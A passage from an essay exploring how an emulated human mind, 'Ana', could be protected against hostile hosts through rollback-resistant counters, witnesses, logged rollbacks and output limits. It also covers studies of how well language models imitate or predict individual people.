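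Repeating the four lost days to catch up also takes four days on a machine that runs Ana at human speed, or under ten hours on one ten times as fast. Ana notices nothing odd, but if Bostrom is right that repeated experiences count again, the pain of a toothache she had on Tuesday counts twice. Nightly backups would limit the repeat to a day.

The commenter pointed out that a person in a hostile environment probably wouldn't have the inputs, which would make her backups useless. Ana could guard against this by having the controller accept each input only after her sister's computer has signed a receipt for a copy of it. But Ana would then pause whenever the controller couldn't reach that computer.

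### A crash at the wrong moment

The counter chip can strand Ana even if everybody is honest. Suppose her state and the chip are both at number 41.

1. The host sends the dinner invitation to the chip.
2. The chip signs "invitation, 41" and raises its count to 42.
3. The power fails before the host's computer saves the signature.

Ana's state needs an input numbered 41, but the chip will now sign only for 42, so nobody can ever run her file even though it is undamaged. Protected processors don't solve this by themselves. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on keeping groups of protected servers in agreement, notes that these processors still lack state continuity.

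Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built, recovers from such crashes by repeating an input only if it matches the record in the security chip. Ana's chip could use the same rule. The host saves the invitation on disk before sending it, and the chip stores a hash of the last input it signed. After the crash, he sends the invitation again. The hash matches, so the chip signs "invitation, 41" a second time and leaves its count at 42. If he sends the bad news instead, the hash doesn't match, so the chip signs "bad news, 42", which Ana's state at 41 rejects.

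A chip that stores only one input can't replace an hour of signatures the host has lost. A chip that also stored the running summary of Ana's history could, though Memoir doesn't do this. The host would give it an earlier summary and every input since. The chip would hash them in order and, if the result matched its current summary, sign the inputs again.

### Deleted, paused or alone

A host who wants Ana gone can delete her latest state or never run it again. He can also run her but cut her off from everyone. She could then retreat into her virtual home, but one commenter objected that this would be solitary confinement. The reply was that two people in their own homes could have a call that felt like sitting in the same room. That is true in ordinary life, but Ana's host carries her calls and can end them.

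Others in the discussion suggested that Ana invite people into her home. A guest without protection of her own would be at Ana's mercy. A guest who brought her own encrypted home would run under two layers of encryption. If each layer makes computation 4,000 times slower, as in the fraud-detection test, two layers make it 16 million times slower. Ana could instead keep a modified copy of herself for company, but the copy would be a prisoner too.

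Pausing is probably the better choice. Ana could tell the home to wake her only when a message arrives with her sister's signature, and she wouldn't experience the wait. She should name several people or institutions in case the wait lasts sixty years.

The reply to the sceptic who doubted the whole scheme was that a host who can't exploit Ana has no reason to acquire her. That may be true of a host who wants cheap labour, but not of one who hates her. Without protection, he could torture a thousand copies of Ana. The guarantee and the virtual home take away his cruellest options, because he can't reach her simulated nerves, start a second Ana or make her forget what he tried last time. But he can still kill her, isolate her until she pauses herself, or repeat the worst hour he has recorded, and he can refuse to tell her family which of these he has done. One commenter thought deletion was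 still better than slavery and torture, and added that anyone who disagreed could leave her program unprotected.

The sceptic suggested an outside agency that regularly checks that everyone is running and punishes hosts who can't show it. The agency could send Ana a new random number every day, and she could sign it along with a count of the hours she had experienced since the last check. Her host couldn't prepare the answer in advance, because he wouldn't know the random number. She could also add an encrypted complaint. The checks would deter a host who feared punishment and would quickly alert her family if she disappeared, but they couldn't bring her back.

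### Who may bring her back?

Ana could relax the guarantee to let someone restart her from an old backup if her latest state is lost. But people could then roll her back by falsely claiming that state was lost.

Ana could leave the decision to five witnesses, such as her sister, a lawyer and three charities, and require three of them to confirm the loss. They can inspect a burned building, but they can't verify that no other copy of a file exists. If the host has hidden her latest state and still has her chip, he can keep running the later Ana while the witnesses restart the earlier one on a new chip, so their attempt to rescue her would fork her.

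Ana could reduce this risk by making each chip's authority expire. The controller might require a renewal signed by three witnesses after every 26 million inputs, which is about thirty days of her life. Once the witnesses had declared her lost, they would refuse to renew the old chip, and a hidden Ana would stop when its current authority expired. A distributed counter run by the witnesses would prevent the fork, because they could refuse the hidden Ana's next input.

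Three dishonest witnesses could still roll Ana back. They might be acting for her family rather than the host, if her family preferred her as she was before she changed her religion. Requiring four signatures would make this harder, but two witnesses could then block a genuine rescue.

Ana could also limit in advance how much time she may lose. If she chose a week, the controller would compare the backup with the latest step for which the witnesses hold a receipt, and reject the backup if it was more than a week behind. If the only surviving backup was eight days behind, she would die because of the limit. The question of which self may consent comes up here too, because the Ana who sets the limit isn't the one who would lose the week.

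A limit on lost time doesn't stop a reset attack, because a host who needs three thousand ten-minute conversations never has to roll Ana back by more than ten minutes at a time. She would also have to limit the number of recoveries, perhaps to one a year. Even one rollback could expose the secret number she uses to identify herself, so she should replace her keys after every recovery.

Another approach is to allow rollbacks but keep a permanent record of each one. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, REBOUND, built for companies that release software. These companies often return to an earlier release when a new one crashes, but systems like Memoir treat every return to an old state as an attack.

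REBOUND records an authorised rollback as a step forward. If release 7 is faulty, an administrator can restore the contents of release 5 as release 8. The hardware counter rises from 7 to 8, release 7 stays in the history, and the log records who ordered the change and why. Similarly, rolling Ana back from step 4 to state 2 would create step 5 with the contents of state 2.

The hardware signs the current count together with a single hash of the version catalogue, the snapshot list and the log. Otherwise, whoever controls the storage could trick an administrator into restoring an outdated release by showing an old snapshot list with its genuine signature. Ana's host could hide yesterday's backup from her witnesses in the same way.

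Administrators can also mark a version as one that nobody may restore. The mark stays in the record even after they delete the data. Ana might use this for snapshots from a week when a cult manipulated her.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on cloud servers with AMD's memory protection. REBOUND raised the time to build and deploy a large database program from 220 to 230 seconds, and added less than a second for two smaller programs. Rollbacks took about 20 seconds, including less than one second added by REBOUND. After about 100 releases of 25 items each, every operation took half a second to a second per item. That is too slow for ten inputs a second, but would be fast enough for Ana's nightly backups and rare rollbacks.

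Ana's ordinary steps would still need Memoir's rule. After a crash, REBOUND raises its counter by two, which cancels any unfinished operation. If a crash cancelled a step of her life this way, her host could watch her hesitate, cut the power and try a different question.

REBOUND doesn't stop an authorised person from ordering a harmful rollback or marking every good backup as unusable. It does stop them from hiding it, though the log records whatever reason they chose to give. Burke and colleagues mention requiring approval from two people out of three, or limiting how often anyone can take these actions, but leave both to future work. A company can undo a bad rollback if it kept release 7, but if somebody has deleted the later Ana, the log only helps to identify who did it.

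The log would still help a restored Ana, who can't remember whether she agreed to the rollback. If the controller made the log entry part of her first input, she would learn at once how much she had lost and who had ordered the rollback.

| Design | What it allows after a loss | Who could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict guarantee | Catching up from a backup with every original input | A host who destroys the inputs |
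| Witnesses | Restarting from a backup if three of five confirm the loss | Three who lie, or three who refuse to help |
| Limits set in advance | Losing at most a week, once a year | Someone who fakes a loss, or destroys all the recent backups |
| Logged rollback | Any rollback by someone with permission | Anyone with permission, though not in secret |

Ana could combine the last three, so that a rollback needed three witnesses, stayed within her limits and was logged. An attacker would then need three accomplices to make her lose one week, and she would learn their names from the log when she woke.

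### Copies from before the guarantee

*Secure homes for digital people* points out that a person could start without the guarantee and add it later, once she had hardware she trusted. This would leave any earlier copies unprotected, including the original brain scan.

Someone with such a file could start several copies and put each one through the set-up with its own chip. Each copy would have a genuine chip and be right to believe that nobody could fork her from then on. Ana therefore can't conclude from the guarantee that she is the only Ana.

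An old copy also knows Ana's old passwords. If the set-up takes its random numbers from Ana's own state, somebody with an unprotected copy may be able to repeat the set-up and read her new keys. Christiano thinks, but isn't sure, that with extra work his quantum scheme could withstand an attacker who has an earlier copy. Ana should use random numbers from an outside source and agree new passwords with her friends once the guarantee is in place.

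Sealing the scan before anybody runs it would be safest, though Ana would still have to trust the laboratory to delete the original.

### A flaw in the home, or in Ana

The guarantee stops the host from trying trillions of malicious messages on one state of Ana. But if other people use the same home software, he can install an empty home, search it for a flaw that leaks the occupant's code, and then send Ana a single message that exploits it.

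Her home will therefore need repairs. Memoir has a method for replacing a program safely. The old program checks that the developer approved the new one, encrypts its state so that only the new program can read it, and then refuses all further requests. For Ana, the risk would be that someone who stole the developer's signing key could send her a "repair" that published her mind. She could require independent reviewers to sign as well. Old snapshots still contain the flawed home, but the guarantee prevents anyone from sending them the malicious message, because it would be a new input.

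Ana may be easier to fool than the software. The guarantee limits the host to one continuous conversation with her, so she can remember his earlier attempts and, if he lets her call, ask her sister for advice. That makes it harder to talk her into giving away her code, but fraudsters deceive people without rewinding them, and the host would still need to succeed only once.

A limit on how fast she can send data out might work better than a rule against disclosure. Suppose her state takes up a hundred terabytes and the home lets out one megabyte a second, enough for sharp video. Sending out a full copy of herself would then take more than three years, leaving her plenty of time to change her mind. The home could also delay permission to fork, and tell her witnesses about it.

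### Rehearsing on an imitation

A host may not need Ana's code to rehearse a conversation with her. One commenter under Christiano's essay suggested that an attacker could train a model on what she hears and says, then use it to predict the responses he would get if he could rewind her. The commenter expected future models to capture so much about people in general that they would need very little data from Ana.

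So far, language models are poor at imitating an ordinary person's writing. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models samples from each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a new review in the same style. An attempt succeeded if an authorship test placed the new review close enough to the reviewer's own. Five of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 29 to 36 per cent of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews repeated about 700 sentences exactly, while the human reviewers' own texts shared only 58. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) had already found that older models were poor at imitating everyday writers.

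Results from live conversation are less clear. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an imitation of one of its authors, built from ten years of messages, on 20 friends and colleagues. Each person chatted with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes. They picked the machine in 7 of 20 rounds when the other partner was the real author, and in 7 of 10 when it was another friend pretending to be the author.

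Neither result differs reliably from chance with so few rounds. The chats were also about set problems, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, which discouraged the personal questions that would expose an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another test in which imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

Predicting Ana's choices matters more to her host than matching her style. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that models given long interviews with real people predicted their survey answers with a score of 0.83, against 0.74 for models told only facts such as age and sex. The score accounts for people not always repeating their own answers. In economic games, which are closer to a negotiation, the score was only 0.66.

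Other tests found less benefit from personal data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models were 74.8 per cent accurate with detailed information about each person and 74.6 per cent accurate with only demographic facts, while random answers scored 62.9 per cent. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave GPT-4 and three other older models people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts didn't consistently help, and adding more didn't reliably reduce the errors.

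These models would be poor substitutes for a snapshot of Ana, but a host could benefit even from a predictor that is often wrong. Suppose one approach in a million would persuade her to sign, and a predictor recognises the right one 90 per cent of the time but also wrongly recommends one in every 10,000 of the others. Out of a million approaches, it would recommend about a hundred. If the host picked one of these at random, he would succeed about 0.9 per cent of the time, which is 9,000 times the success rate of guessing. He would still almost certainly fail with Ana, and she would remember the attempt. But if he tried this on a thousand people, he could expect about nine to sign.

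The host would also have better data than these researchers had. He knows everything he says to Ana, everything she answers and how long she takes to answer. If she keeps a log of her inputs for recovery, she should encrypt it, because it would be excellent training material. She should also encrypt her conversations with her sister, so that he has only what she says to him and to strangers.

The commenter suggested a program that rephrases everything Ana says to hide her habits. This might stop an imitator from copying her style, but the host would still learn whether she agreed or refused. Talking only to people she trusts would reveal less, though the commenter recognised that this would make it hard to form lasting friendships with outsiders. A predictor trained on her conversations couldn't reliably produce a random password she had never revealed, whereas a host who could reset her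 might eventually get it out of her.
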